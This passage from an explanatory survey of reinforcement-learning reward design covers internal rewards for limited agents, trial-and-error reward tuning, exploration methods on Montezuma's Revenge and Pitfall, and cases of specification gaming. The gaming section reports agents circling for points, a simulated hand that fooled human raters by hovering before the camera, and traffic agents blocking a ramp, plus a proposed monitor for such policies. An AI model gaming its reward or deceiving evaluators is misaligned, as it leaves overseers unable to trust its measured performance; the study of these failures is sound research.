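The small penalty is safe here only because every lifetime has the same length, unlike the attempts at the lock.

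### Agents with limits

An agent that could work out the best policy from the food reward alone would not need an extra reward for opening boxes. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) generalizes this observation. It separates the designer's reward, which measures success, from the internal reward, which the agent learns from, and argues that a different internal reward helps because real agents have limits. An agent may plan only a few steps ahead, remember too little, or use a learning method that makes poor use of experience.

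They conjecture that the gain disappears for an agent without these limits, meaning one that follows the best possible rule for choosing actions, including how to explore, based on everything it has seen so far. Such an agent already does as well as possible on the designer's reward, so no other reward can improve it.

They tested this with a simulated bird in a 3×3 grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird learns how the grid works and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. The designer's reward is 1 per worm. The internal reward adds a bonus for actions that the bird hasn't taken recently in its current position:

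reward = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. The search chooses the weights β₁ and β₂.

In this grid the bird never needs to look more than 8 steps ahead, so with a planning depth of 8 or more the plain reward for worms is already optimal and the bonus can't improve on it. With a depth of 0 the bird moves at random whatever its reward, so the bonus makes no difference there either. At depths in between, the bonus helped a great deal, and at some it was worth at least as much as two extra steps of planning. Only depth changes across these runs, so they are the clearest evidence for the conjecture, though only in one very small world.

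In a second version, the bird cannot see the worm until it is standing on it. The bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but it doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked, and it plans as if its current view were all it needed to know. In the 2010 paper on the boxes, Singh and colleagues report results over lifetimes of 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5 worms on average, and a bird rewarded only for eating worms ate 1.1. With the best weights, 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the bonus, the bird ate 408.7.

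The faithful reward did much worse here than random movement because the bird typically ate a worm and then got stuck. Its model predicted food where it had found food before, but it needed to keep exploring for its whole life. Singh and colleagues argue that no potential-based bonus could have fixed this, because such a bonus doesn't change the optimal policy, and under this faulty model the optimal policy is the one that gets stuck.

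Giving the agent memory worked better than tuning its bonus. In longer runs by Sorg and colleagues, the bird with the tuned bonus ate 0.0745 worms per step, while one that kept track of which corridors it had checked since its last meal ate 0.1153. The bonus made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory.

A designer who accepts this argument judges a reward by the behaviour of the agent that learns from it, rather than by whether it describes the goal. But a reward chosen for a weak agent may not suit a stronger one. Sorg and colleagues also trained a Q-learner on Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing its tip above a line. The designer's goal was to finish 50 attempts in as little time as possible. The best internal reward was about h − 0.1 per step, where h is the height of the tip and the line is at 0.5. It sped up learning at nearly every setting they tried. But an agent that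 could hold the tip just below the line would earn about 0.4 on every step and have no reason to finish. The Q-learner didn't find such a policy in 50 attempts, and the arm's motor may not allow one.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Most designers try a reward, watch the agent, adjust the numbers and try again, rather than searching through thousands of rewards by computer. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues reported that 92% of 24 expert practitioners had designed their latest reward this way. They then checked whether such rewards were overfit, meaning that they suited one algorithm or setting and worked badly with others, and whether they stated the wrong task.

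Their test was a version of Hungry-Thirsty, a task from the 2009 paper. Food is in one corner of a grid and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after a drink it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry, so drinking doesn't raise it directly. Singh and colleagues had tried 3,240 rewards on the task, and every one that beat the best food-only reward penalized thirst. The best penalty for being thirsty while hungry was 0.04, and only penalties close to that value helped, which suggests that the reward may not work elsewhere.

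Booth and colleagues trained Q-learners on 5,196 rewards for this task, ten agents per reward, and ranked the rewards by the agents' fitness. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.07 between the rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8, so a random pair of rewards kept its order only about 54% of the time. It was 0.11 between the rankings at two learning rates.

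They repeated the exercise with 107 rewards and four algorithms: Q-learning, PPO, DDQN (a deep Q-network) and A2C (another policy-gradient method). Most pairs of algorithms ranked the rewards in unrelated orders, and even the closest pair, PPO and A2C, had a correlation of only 0.25. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, out of about a million possible.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because an average over ten runs can be far off. When Booth and colleagues ran the same reward 30 more times with DDQN, the average was about 139,000. But the gap to A2C remained clear, as did the largest gaps between discount factors, which they checked with 1,000 more runs per setting.

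Two of the winners were faithful rewards. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the designer's measure, which gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. For Q-learning with γ = 0.99, the best of the 5,196 gave 0.5 without hunger and −0.05 with it, and ignored thirst. Agents in the boxes also explored well with this kind of reward, which gives a small penalty for hunger.

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, to train the best agent they could in an hour. Each participant chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and those with the ten best agents received a $10 bonus. Any of the available algorithms could learn this task from the success measure alone, but 97% of the participants added other rewards. They tried about four rewards each.

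Booth and colleagues checked whether each final reward stated the task correctly by comparing the best policy under that reward with the best policy under the true measure. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards stated the task correctly. Only 47% did when food and water were as far apart as possible, so more than half of these experienced designers had misstated a simple task.

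One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. If the food is nine steps from the water, an agent with these rewards does better never to leave the water, even though the order of preference looks sensible. By staying and drinking, it earns 0.3 per step. If it goes for the food and is lucky enough to get there before it is thirsty, it earns 2.7 on the way, about 10 while it eats and −9 on the way back. That is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Most participants (83%) chose numbers by asking how good each state was. Only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time. Overlooking this also sent Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle round in circles.

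The figure for overfitting is weaker. Booth and colleagues counted a participant as overfitting if a reward that the participant had tried and dropped beat the final one by a set margin with at least one of three standard algorithms. By this test, 15 of 22 eligible participants (68%) had overfit. But using three algorithms gives each participant three chances to be counted as overfitting, each score averages only ten runs, and the test ignores the algorithm and settings that the participant had chosen. Overfitting does no harm if the reward is used only with the agent it was tuned for.

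Singh, Lewis and Barto's formula includes the agent, so they would expect a reward's success to depend on the agent. This dependence becomes a problem when researchers tune a reward for one algorithm and then use it to compare that algorithm with others. The comparison is unfair, and more so if they also report the reward as the measure of success.

A tuned reward may carry over to a new task if the agent stays the same. Sorg and colleagues tuned a reward for a bird in a grid with a dark room, where it couldn't tell two squares apart. The reward penalized the bird for entering places that its model predicted badly. In a second grid, where a fan blew the bird away from the worm, the bird ate 0.0782 worms per step with this reward, 0.0806 with a reward tuned for that grid, and 0.0335 with the plain reward for worms. The two grids are very alike, so this is weak evidence.

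Booth and colleagues recommend that designers define two rewards, one to state the problem and one for the agent to learn from, which is tuned like any other setting of the learning algorithm. Sorg and colleagues made the same separation between the designer's reward and the internal one. This approach requires a measure of success that the designer can compute. Booth and colleagues studied only this one grid world, and they acknowledge that many tasks lack such a measure. Where a task has a clear success condition, a success-only reward can serve as the measure even if the agent learns from a different reward.

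## Montezuma's Revenge and the search for a first reward, 2013–2021

Singh, Sorg, Booth and their colleagues compared rewards in grid worlds of a few dozen squares. From 2013, DeepMind and other groups trained agents on much larger environments, the video games of the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. An emulator called the Arcade Learning Environment runs the game, shows the agent the screen, and passes on each change in the score as the reward. The games' makers had set the scoring decades earlier, so researchers could change only how the agent learned from it. Of these games, *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game from 1984, took the agents longest to learn.

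### The first room

The player starts on a platform in a room with two locked doors and a key. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) lists the steps to reach the key: climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a moving skull, and climb up a third ladder. The key is worth 100 points, and carrying it back to open a door is worth another 300. The player loses a life by falling or touching the skull on the way.

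As in the lock, the chances of getting through each stage multiply, and Salimans and Chen report that random play earns a reward only about once every half a million steps. That is about nine hours of play at 15 actions a second, the usual rate for Atari agents. Over a training run of 50 million steps, random play would reach the key about 100 times, so the first reward is rare but reachable. Later rewards are much rarer, because the agent has to repeat the whole sequence, survive the way back and open a door before it can see another room.

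In Montezuma's Revenge, the score stays at zero until the agent first touches the key, so at the start it works like a success-only reward. It is not strictly one, because the agent can earn more points as it moves through the level, including for collecting gems and killing enemies.

The score also doesn't quite rank policies by how far they get. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), the first level has 24 rooms, and to pass it the player must visit at least 15 of them, collect three of the four keys, and save two of those keys until the third-to-last room. Opening a door earns points immediately, so an agent that uses its keys as soon as it can may be unable to finish the level.

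Early agents made little progress in Montezuma's Revenge. HyperAI's leaderboard, *Atari Games On Atari 2600 Montezumas Revenge*, gives an average of 10.7 points for the best learner in the paper that introduced the Atari benchmark. The first key is worth 100 points, so if that agent never got past the key, it found it in about one game out of nine. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) did better than skilled humans on many of the Atari games but, according to Aeon's *Teaching an AI to beat video games still takes human imagination*, could not score a single point on this one. *First return then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) gives the average human score as 4,753.

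### Paying for unfamiliar screens

One response was to add an exploration bonus, so the agent had something to learn from before it found the key. In a small grid, the bonus can depend on how many times the agent has visited each square. Counting visits this way doesn't work in a video game, because moving a skull by one pixel makes a new screen, and nearly every count would be 0 or 1.

Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind solved this problem in 2016 with pseudo-counts. They trained a model to estimate how probable each screen is, given all the screens so far. Call the model's estimate for a screen ρ, and its estimate after it has seen that screen once more ρ′. If the model simply counted, a screen that had come up N times among n would have

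ρ = N / n and ρ′ = (N + 1) / (n + 1).

Solving these two equations for N gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

For a screen that has appeared twice in 100 observations, ρ is 2/100, ρ′ is 3/101, and the formula returns 2. The formula also gives sensible answers for screens the agent has never seen. If a screen differs from familiar ones only in the position of the skull, its probability is already fairly high and one more sighting hardly changes it, so N is large. The probability of the first screen of a new room might go from one in a million to one in a thousand, which makes N about 0.001. The bonus is roughly proportional to 1/√N, so the agent now gets a reward for climbing down the first ladder. It earns a large bonus for entering a new room and little for seeing an old one for the hundredth time.

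Salimans and Chen list a score of 6,600 for this method and 3,705.5 for a 2017 version that used a neural network as the probability model. They warn that researchers had no standard way of measuring scores on this game, so the later version may not have been worse.

In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI introduced random network distillation (RND), which does not need the probability model. It uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent visits. Its error is small on familiar screens and large on new ones, and the agent receives this error as its bonus. The numbers can be meaningless as long as they are hard to predict without training on similar screens.

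HyperAI's leaderboard lists RND's average score as 8,152, well above the average human's. GamesBeat reported that its best version found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and occasionally all 24. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018) reports that the best algorithm on the game by November 2018 averaged 11,347 points and had solved the first level at one point in one of ten tries.

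Other researchers rewarded steps toward the key more directly. Lewis's *Algorithm helps AI triumph in legendary Atari game* describes a system from RMIT University in Melbourne that gave the agent small "pellet" rewards for subgoals such as climbing a ladder. Its lead researcher, Fabio Zambetta, claimed that the system identified subgoals about ten times faster than DeepMind's agent.

Novelty bonuses have a known weakness, which researchers usually illustrate with a television. Suppose an agent is looking for the exit of a maze, and a television on one wall shows random static. Every frame of static is new, so a count-based bonus never runs out and the agent does best to stand and watch. RND removes one source of this problem, because its second network predicts something about the current screen rather than what will happen next. But a screen full of fresh noise can still earn a bonus.

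In 2020, Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues tested several popular exploration bonuses with the same learning algorithm on the whole set of Atari games, because papers that introduced a new bonus had often changed the algorithm or the network too. The bonuses raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge. On the other games where rewards are hard to find, they gave no meaningful gain over occasional random actions, and on the easy games they often did worse. These results held with five times as much training. Taïga and colleagues suggested that part of the progress on Montezuma's Revenge came from changes in network design, and that good results on this one game had hidden how slowly exploration was improving in general.

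Among methods that use novelty bonuses, DeepMind's Agent57, also from 2020, is the best answer to that criticism, because it beat the human average on every game in the standard set of 57. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, it combines a bonus for what is new within the current game with one for what is new over the whole of training. It learns many Q-functions at once, each with a different balance between the bonus and the score, and learns during training which one earns the most. This lets it explore heavily in Montezuma's Revenge and hardly at all in games where the score alone is enough to learn from. It averaged 9,352 on Montezuma's Revenge after training for 100 billion frames, or about 53 years of continuous play.

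### Starting near the end

Salimans and Chen, then at OpenAI, kept the same reward but changed where each attempt began. They recorded one demonstration of the game and started the agent near the end of the recording, where it needed only a few right actions to match the demonstrator's score. When the agent could do that often enough, they moved the starting point back a little. By the time the starting point reached the beginning of the game, the agent had learned to play everything after it.

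In the 20-position lock, the agent first starts at position 20, where one random choice in three opens the lock. Once it has learned that choice, it starts at position 19, and so on back to position 1. The Q-learner whose table starts at zero needs three tries on average at each position, so it learns the whole combination in about 60 attempts. If it always started from position 1, it would need 3.5 billion attempts on average to succeed once. Salimans and Chen tested the idea on a similar problem, the "blind cliff walk", in which one of two actions at every step sends the agent over a cliff. With N steps, the learning time grew in proportion to 2^N from the normal start and in proportion to N² when the agent started from points along the demonstration.

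The demonstration for Montezuma's Revenge scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes of play. Salimans and Chen, who describe themselves as novices, recorded it with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. Expert players score more than ten times as much without such a tool. In training, 1,024 copies of the game ran in parallel. Each attempt started from a point in the demonstration, and that point moved earlier whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the demonstrator's score from there on. Training used 50 billion frames and took two weeks on 128 GPUs.

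The agent scored 74,500. It could outscore the demonstrator because its reward was always the game score, and the demonstration only determined where it started. It picked up diamonds that the demonstrator had missed. Two earlier methods that learned partly by imitation scored 29,384 using demonstrations of play and 41,098 using YouTube videos.

The agent also used a key that reappeared about four and a half minutes into its game, and accounts differ on why it reappeared. The notes published with the code, OpenAI's *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), say that the agent learned "to exploit a flaw in the emulator" to make the key reappear. In their December 2018 paper, Salimans and Chen instead call it "a feature of the game that was unknown to us" and say that the key returns after enough time has passed. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026)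 also treats the returning key as part of the game. The claim that the agent beat the game by exploiting an emulator flaw therefore relies on a description that its own researchers later dropped.

The result was fragile. To test whether an agent has learned to play or only to repeat one sequence of actions, researchers use "sticky actions", where the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 at each step. The agent's average score fell from 74,500 to 10,000 with sticky actions, and to 8,400 with a 1% chance of a random action at each step. Salimans and Chen say that such disturbances also hurt human players, though less. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) reports that some runs on the game failed altogether. The run that worked needed a restart from a saved copy halfway through, and the researchers couldn't find settings that worked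 throughout two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

### Go-Explore: detachment and derailment

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues at Uber wanted to find such a recording without a human player. They started with a two-part explanation of why novelty bonuses fail.

Ecoffet and colleagues call the first problem detachment. In a maze with one corridor leading left and one leading right, an agent might explore part of the left corridor, using up the bonuses there, and then by chance spend some time on the right. Meanwhile its network changes, and it forgets how to walk to the place where it stopped on the left. The unexplored area beyond that place would still earn a bonus, but the path to it no longer does, so nothing leads the agent back. Letting old bonuses grow back doesn't solve this, they argue, because the same sequence can then repeat endlessly.

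The second problem is derailment. To explore, an agent has to take some random actions, and most algorithms take them at the same rate everywhere. If the edge of the explored area is 100 exact actions from the start and 5% of the agent's actions are random, the agent gets there without a random action only 0.6% of the time. Lowering the rate makes the edge easier to reach, but then the agent explores very little there.

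Go-Explore keeps a list of the places it has reached, returns to one of them without exploring on the way, and then explores from there.

The program shrinks each screen to a small, coarse greyscale image and treats all screens that give the same image as one "cell". It adjusts the coarseness as it goes, so that recent screens spread fairly evenly over a manageable number of cells. An archive stores the saved emulator state for each cell and the sequence of actions that led there. The program picks a cell at random with a weight of 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of exploration rounds that have visited the cell, so a cell with C = 99 has a tenth of the weight of one with C = 0. It then loads the saved state, without replaying the game to that point, and takes 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that it tends to keep moving in one direction. It adds every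 new cell to the archive. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, the new route replaces the old one.

Go-Explore's first phase trains no neural network, so a reward of zero can't stall learning, and its archive records progress even when the score doesn't change. But this phase produces only a list of button presses that works if the game responds in exactly the same way each time. A second phase, which Ecoffet and colleagues call robustification, uses such lists to train a policy. It applies Salimans and Chen's backward method with sticky actions switched on, replacing the single human demonstration with ten recordings from separate runs of the first phase.

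Across runs, the first phase found games that scored 24,758 points on average, and the policies after robustification averaged 43,791. The policies scored higher because training on the score is better at making small improvements, and because each policy could learn from the best of its ten recordings. The best earlier result with sticky actions was 11,618.

### What knowledge of the game adds

Ecoffet and colleagues also ran Go-Explore with cells they designed for this game. A cell now combined the level, the room, the agent's position on a coarse grid, and the keys it was holding. They also changed how the program chose cells, giving extra weight to those with more keys and dividing a cell's weight by ten for each level it lay behind the furthest one reached.

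With game knowledge, the policies averaged 1,731,645 points, about 40 times as many as without it. An earlier version of the paper, from 2019, had reported an average of over 650,000 with game knowledge and, without it, about the same score as the later version. The human record is 1.2 million. The emulator's time limit of 400,000 frames held the agents back. Without the limit, one agent often passed 40 million points in about 58 hours of play.

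People who cite the larger score as evidence that a machine can learn the game from scratch overlook this help. Unlike with shaping, the designers used their knowledge only to decide which places count as different cells and which cells to search from. The reward in the second phase was still the game's score, rescaled by a constant. A bad choice of cells can waste a search, but it can't make a wrong policy earn the most reward.

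The other objection is that the method relies on saved states to return to earlier moments in the Atari emulator, which a robot that has dropped a cup can't do. When Uber announced its results, Irpan (2018), a machine learning researcher, wrote that there was already controversy about them. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that researchers train most robots in simulators, which can also save and load states. That answers the objection where a good simulator exists.

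There is also a subtler problem, which they illustrate with a robot that has to cross a busy highway. With saved states, the program can dash forward, save, and retry from there until lucky moves get it across. That route is shorter than the one over a footbridge, so it replaces the footbridge route in the archive. No policy could follow it reliably, because the cars are different every time.

To deal with both objections, Ecoffet and colleagues built a version that doesn't load saved states. A neural network learns to travel to a given cell by following the route in the archive, earning a small reward for each stage it passes. It trains entirely with sticky actions. This version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge. During exploration, actions sampled from the trained network found about four times as many new cells as random actions did. But they tested this version only with the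 hand-designed cells, so it doesn't show that Go-Explore can work without saved states and knowledge of the game at the same time.

This version also ran into a bug in the emulator. Losing a life doesn't lower the score, so the agents learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or back to a room's entrance more quickly. They often reached the end of the level on their last life, when the emulator, unlike the original game, doesn't let the player advance to the next level. Ecoffet and colleagues got around this by ending every game at the first death.

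### The same search on a strictly success-only task

The clearest test of Go-Explore with a success-only reward is a simulated robot arm task in the same paper, since Atari scores also reward things other than success. The arm has to pick up an object and put it on a specified one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. It gets a reward only when the object is on the right shelf. PPO, without an added exploration method, found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found a way to do the task for every shelf within 20 million frames, and 99% of its runs produced a reliable policy.

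Ecoffet and colleagues also ran PPO with a count-based bonus, using the same hand-designed cells as Go-Explore, so any difference in results came from the method rather than the designers' knowledge. PPO found no reward in 2 billion frames. All 20 of the runs they analysed discovered how to touch the object and close the gripper around it. But in 18 of them, the agent had grasped the object less than a tenth as often as it had touched it, although grasping was rarer and so earned a larger bonus. The agents had discovered the grasp but couldn't reliably return to it, as the derailment account predicts. This is better evidence for that account than the Atari scores, where many things differ between methods, but it comes from one task.

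### Pitfall

Pitfall, another Atari adventure game, combines sparse rewards with penalties. The player runs through 255 rooms of jungle looking for treasures worth thousands of points each. Touching a rolling log loses a few points, and falling into a hole loses 100. An agent that moves at random hits logs and holes long before it finds a treasure, so it first learns that moving loses points and that standing still, which scores 0, is better than anything else it has tried.

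Researchers call a reward like this deceptive. The score ranks the best policies correctly, since a player who collects the treasures earns far more than one who stands still. But the rewards an untrained agent receives push it toward doing nothing, so each failure makes it less likely to reach the treasures, whereas a failed batch in the lock left the policy unchanged.

A common training practice made this harder. Scores vary a lot between Atari games, so researchers often replaced every positive reward with +1 and every negative reward with −1, which let them use the same settings for all the games. If an agent hits two logs, losing 10 points each time, and then picks up a treasure worth 2,000, it gains 1,980 points in the game. Its training reward for the same route is −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get for standing still.

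Ecoffet and colleagues reported that the best earlier score on Pitfall with sticky actions was 0. The table gives average scores on both games from their paper. The Agent57 scores come from its own researchers, who tested it without sticky actions. Ecoffet and colleagues left those scores out of their main comparison because the games are easier without sticky actions.

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
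|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Agent57 (no sticky actions) | 9,352 | 18,756 |
| Go-Explore, saved states, no game knowledge | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, no saved states, game knowledge | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Go-Explore, saved states, game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |

Penalties don't stop Go-Explore's first phase because a new cell goes into the archive even if the agent lost points on the way there. The score matters only when the program compares two routes to the same cell. On Pitfall, with knowledge of the game, the search visited all 255 rooms, and the resulting policies came close to the maximum score of 112,000. Without that knowledge, Go-Explore scored only slightly above the average human and far below Agent57, the reverse of the two methods' order on Montezuma's Revenge. In the second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues stopped clipping rewards. The first phase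 had already shown how large each game's rewards were, so they could multiply them all by one constant and keep their proportions.

### The game since 2021

The scores above show that a program can play Montezuma's Revenge, but not how to do it with little training and little help. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes it as a game where most methods based on novelty bonuses fail to score at all. The paper introduces a bonus for progress in learning, which fades for random static because the agent's predictions of static never improve. This method reached what the paper calls non-trivial performance within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. In the same experiment, Never Give Up, the method on which DeepMind built Agent57, scored nothing in 50 million steps. The researchers had to write their own version of it, and Agent57 trained for far longer, so the result is weak evidence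 of what the method can eventually do, but it does show how much of the earlier success depended on very long training.

Recent search methods still rely on the designers' knowledge. *TopoExplore* (2026) proposes a new exploration signal and compares it with Go-Explore on this game. Both programs use Go-Explore's hand-designed cells, with the level, room, keys and position read from the emulator's memory, and both use the weights that Ecoffet and colleagues chose by hand.

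*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* uses a tree search that copies the most promising states of the game. The search found a previously undocumented bug. In a room with a torch and a rolling skull, an agent carrying a key loses it and gains points if it jumps left from a rope and hits the skull's platform. The key in the first room comes back after a while, so the agent can fetch it and repeat the trick. Like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle, it can collect rewards forever by going round in a loop, and it never finishes the level. The researchers added a check that discards any copy of the game that has triggered the bug. The score had looked like a safe reward for more than a decade, partly because no agent had been good enough to find this loop.

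Language models have played a more limited role in the game. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to help break a task into reusable skills. A planner then orders the skills, and the agent learns to carry them out through Q-learning. The researchers gave the system five facts: whether the agent is at the middle ladder, the left ladder, the right ladder or the right door, and whether it has the key. These are close to the subgoals that Newell suggested for chess, and they supply much of what an agent otherwise has to discover. The test covered only the first room, where the key and the door together are worth 400 points.

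## Denser rewards that agents gamed, 2016–2026

The score in Montezuma's Revenge mostly rises as the player gets further, but the score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, does not. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the result of training an agent on the CoastRunners score.

### A boat race without a finish

CoastRunners players try to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race and had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing skill.

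The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, the agent scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally. Like the circling bicycle, it earned reward without making progress, but here the score was also the benchmark's measure of skill. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the agent raced better than people. Checking whether the boat had finished would have shown the problem.

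OpenAI suggested three repairs: learning from human demonstrations, having people rate the agent's attempts, and working out a sensible reward from many similar games. The post reports no tests of them. An agent has since gamed human ratings. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated hand that was trained on such ratings to grasp an object. It instead hovered between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the evaluator as if it were grasping.

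### The upside-down brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, tried to train a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. They first gave a reward of 1 on each step when the task was complete and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the arm could learn to lift a brick and to stack one it was already holding. It learned nothing when it had to do both, because random movement almost never completed both stages.

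They then added rewards for progress. The arm received a reaching reward of 0.125 per step for having its fingers around the first brick and a grasping reward of 0.25 for holding it at least 3 cm above the table. The reward for a completed stack was still 1. With only the grasping reward added, the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. With the reaching reward as well, it learned to grasp much sooner but got no further. It learned the whole task only when the rewards also rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second. That took less than 10 million steps, or under 10 hours of practice on 16 robots.

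The arm gamed several versions of this reward. In one, it gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible, since any grip earned the grasping reward. In another, it held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. Suppose 100 steps remain and a failed attempt at stacking loses the brick for good. Holding the brick earns a total reward of 25 and stacking it quickly earns nearly 100, so trying to stack is worthwhile only if it works more than about a quarter of the time. An arm that has just learned to grasp probably succeeds much less often.

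In the third case, which became the best known, Krakovna and colleagues explain that the arm was rewarded for the height of the brick's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the brick. The arm flipped the brick over, which put the bottom face on top. Popov and colleagues blame a wrong reference point on the brick, so the direct fix is to measure from a different point. Krakovna and colleagues say a fuller description of the goal would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Designers can easily miss one of these conditions because people take them for granted.

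Popov and colleagues also found a way to keep the original success-only reward. They started each attempt at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task, much as Salimans and Chen later did with a recorded game. In every training run, the agent then learned to stack reliably within a million steps. This approach needs a human or trained demonstrator that can already stack bricks. A simpler version, which sometimes started the arm with the brick already in its grip, still failed with the success-only reward.

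### Better agents find more loopholes

Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. If so, a reward that worked for one agent can fail for a more capable one. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested this in 2022. They gave agents proxy rewards, which were slightly wrong measures of the true goal, in traffic control, pandemic response, blood-sugar management and an Atari game. They then varied the agents' ability by changing network size, training length, action precision and observation accuracy. The more capable agents often earned more proxy reward but did worse on the true goal.

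In one of the traffic tasks, some self-driving cars have to help traffic merge onto a highway. The true goal is to keep the average journey time short, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, but those with networks above a certain size learned to block the on-ramp so that cars already on the highway could keep moving fast. For example, if eight cars travel at 30 metres per second while two wait on the ramp, the average speed is 24. If all ten merge and slow to 20, the average is lower, so blocking scores higher on the proxy even though merging lets every car finish its journey.

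The change was sudden and therefore hard to anticipate. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen the proxy and the true goal improve together, with no reason to expect the drop. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt proposed a monitoring task rather than a better reward. In this task, a detector compares a new policy with a trusted one of moderate ability and flags abnormal behavior. They also supplied several baseline detectors. This approach could catch a blocked ramp, but it requires a trusted policy and does not show the designer how to correct the reward.

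### Rewards for driving

In 2023 W. Bradley Knox, who also worked on the Hungry-Thirsty study, and colleagues reviewed the rewards that other researchers had used to train self-driving cars. They applied simple checks and found flaws in nearly all of the rewards. The true goal in these papers is safe and efficient driving, and the proxy rewards are weighted sums of measures such as progress, speed and collisions.

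One way to check a driving reward is to calculate how often a car could crash before parking would earn more. Suppose a reward gives 1 per kilometre and −100 per crash, and parking earns 0. Driving earns more than parking as long as the car goes more than 100 kilometres between crashes, whereas human drivers typically go hundreds of thousands of kilometres. Even the most cautious reward that Knox and colleagues tested this way scored driving above parking at a crash rate far higher than their estimate for drunk teenagers.

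A much larger crash penalty could fix the reward, but it would bring back the learning problem. An untrained car crashes on nearly every attempt, so with a penalty of several hundred thousand it would quickly learn to stay parked, as agents in Pitfall learned to stand still. Designers may have chosen small penalties so that the car would at least learn to drive. These flaws concern what the rewards favour, and the review doesn't show that every car trained on them drove dangerously. A car whose training ends early may never discover that it can crash often and still earn a high reward.

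### Dota 2, where shaping worked

Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of gaming by 2020. A list of failures can't show how often denser rewards go wrong, and one of the largest projects ever to use them, OpenAI Five, did well. Its five agents played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 they beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Forbes and colleagues cite the project as a success for reward shaping.

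A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 decisions for each agent. OpenAI rewarded its agents for winning and added many smaller rewards for gold, experience, kills and destroyed buildings, with a penalty for dying. None of these additions measures the true goal, and the shaping was not potential-based, so the 1999 theorem did not guarantee that it would leave the optimal policy unchanged.

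Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI subtracted the other team's average reward from each agent's own, so one team could gain only at the other's expense. Without this, two teams that train against each other could both earn more by collecting gold peacefully for an hour. The smaller rewards are also fairly good signs of who is winning. The researchers judged the agents by their match results, so an agent that collected rewards without trying to win, like the boat that circled in a lagoon, would have lost.

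The shaping may not have been essential. In 2018 OpenAI described an experiment on the simpler one-against-one game in which the agent was rewarded only for winning or losing. It learned about ten times more slowly than with the shaped reward, and its progress stalled for a while mid-training. It still reached the level of semi-professional players, with a skill rating of 70 compared with 90 for OpenAI's best one-against-one agent. The best agent had also trained with far more computing power, so shaping accounts for only part of the difference in rating. But like the backgammon program, the agent learned by playing itself, so the experiment is weak evidence about tasks in which an untrained agent never succeeds.

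### Rewards written by language models

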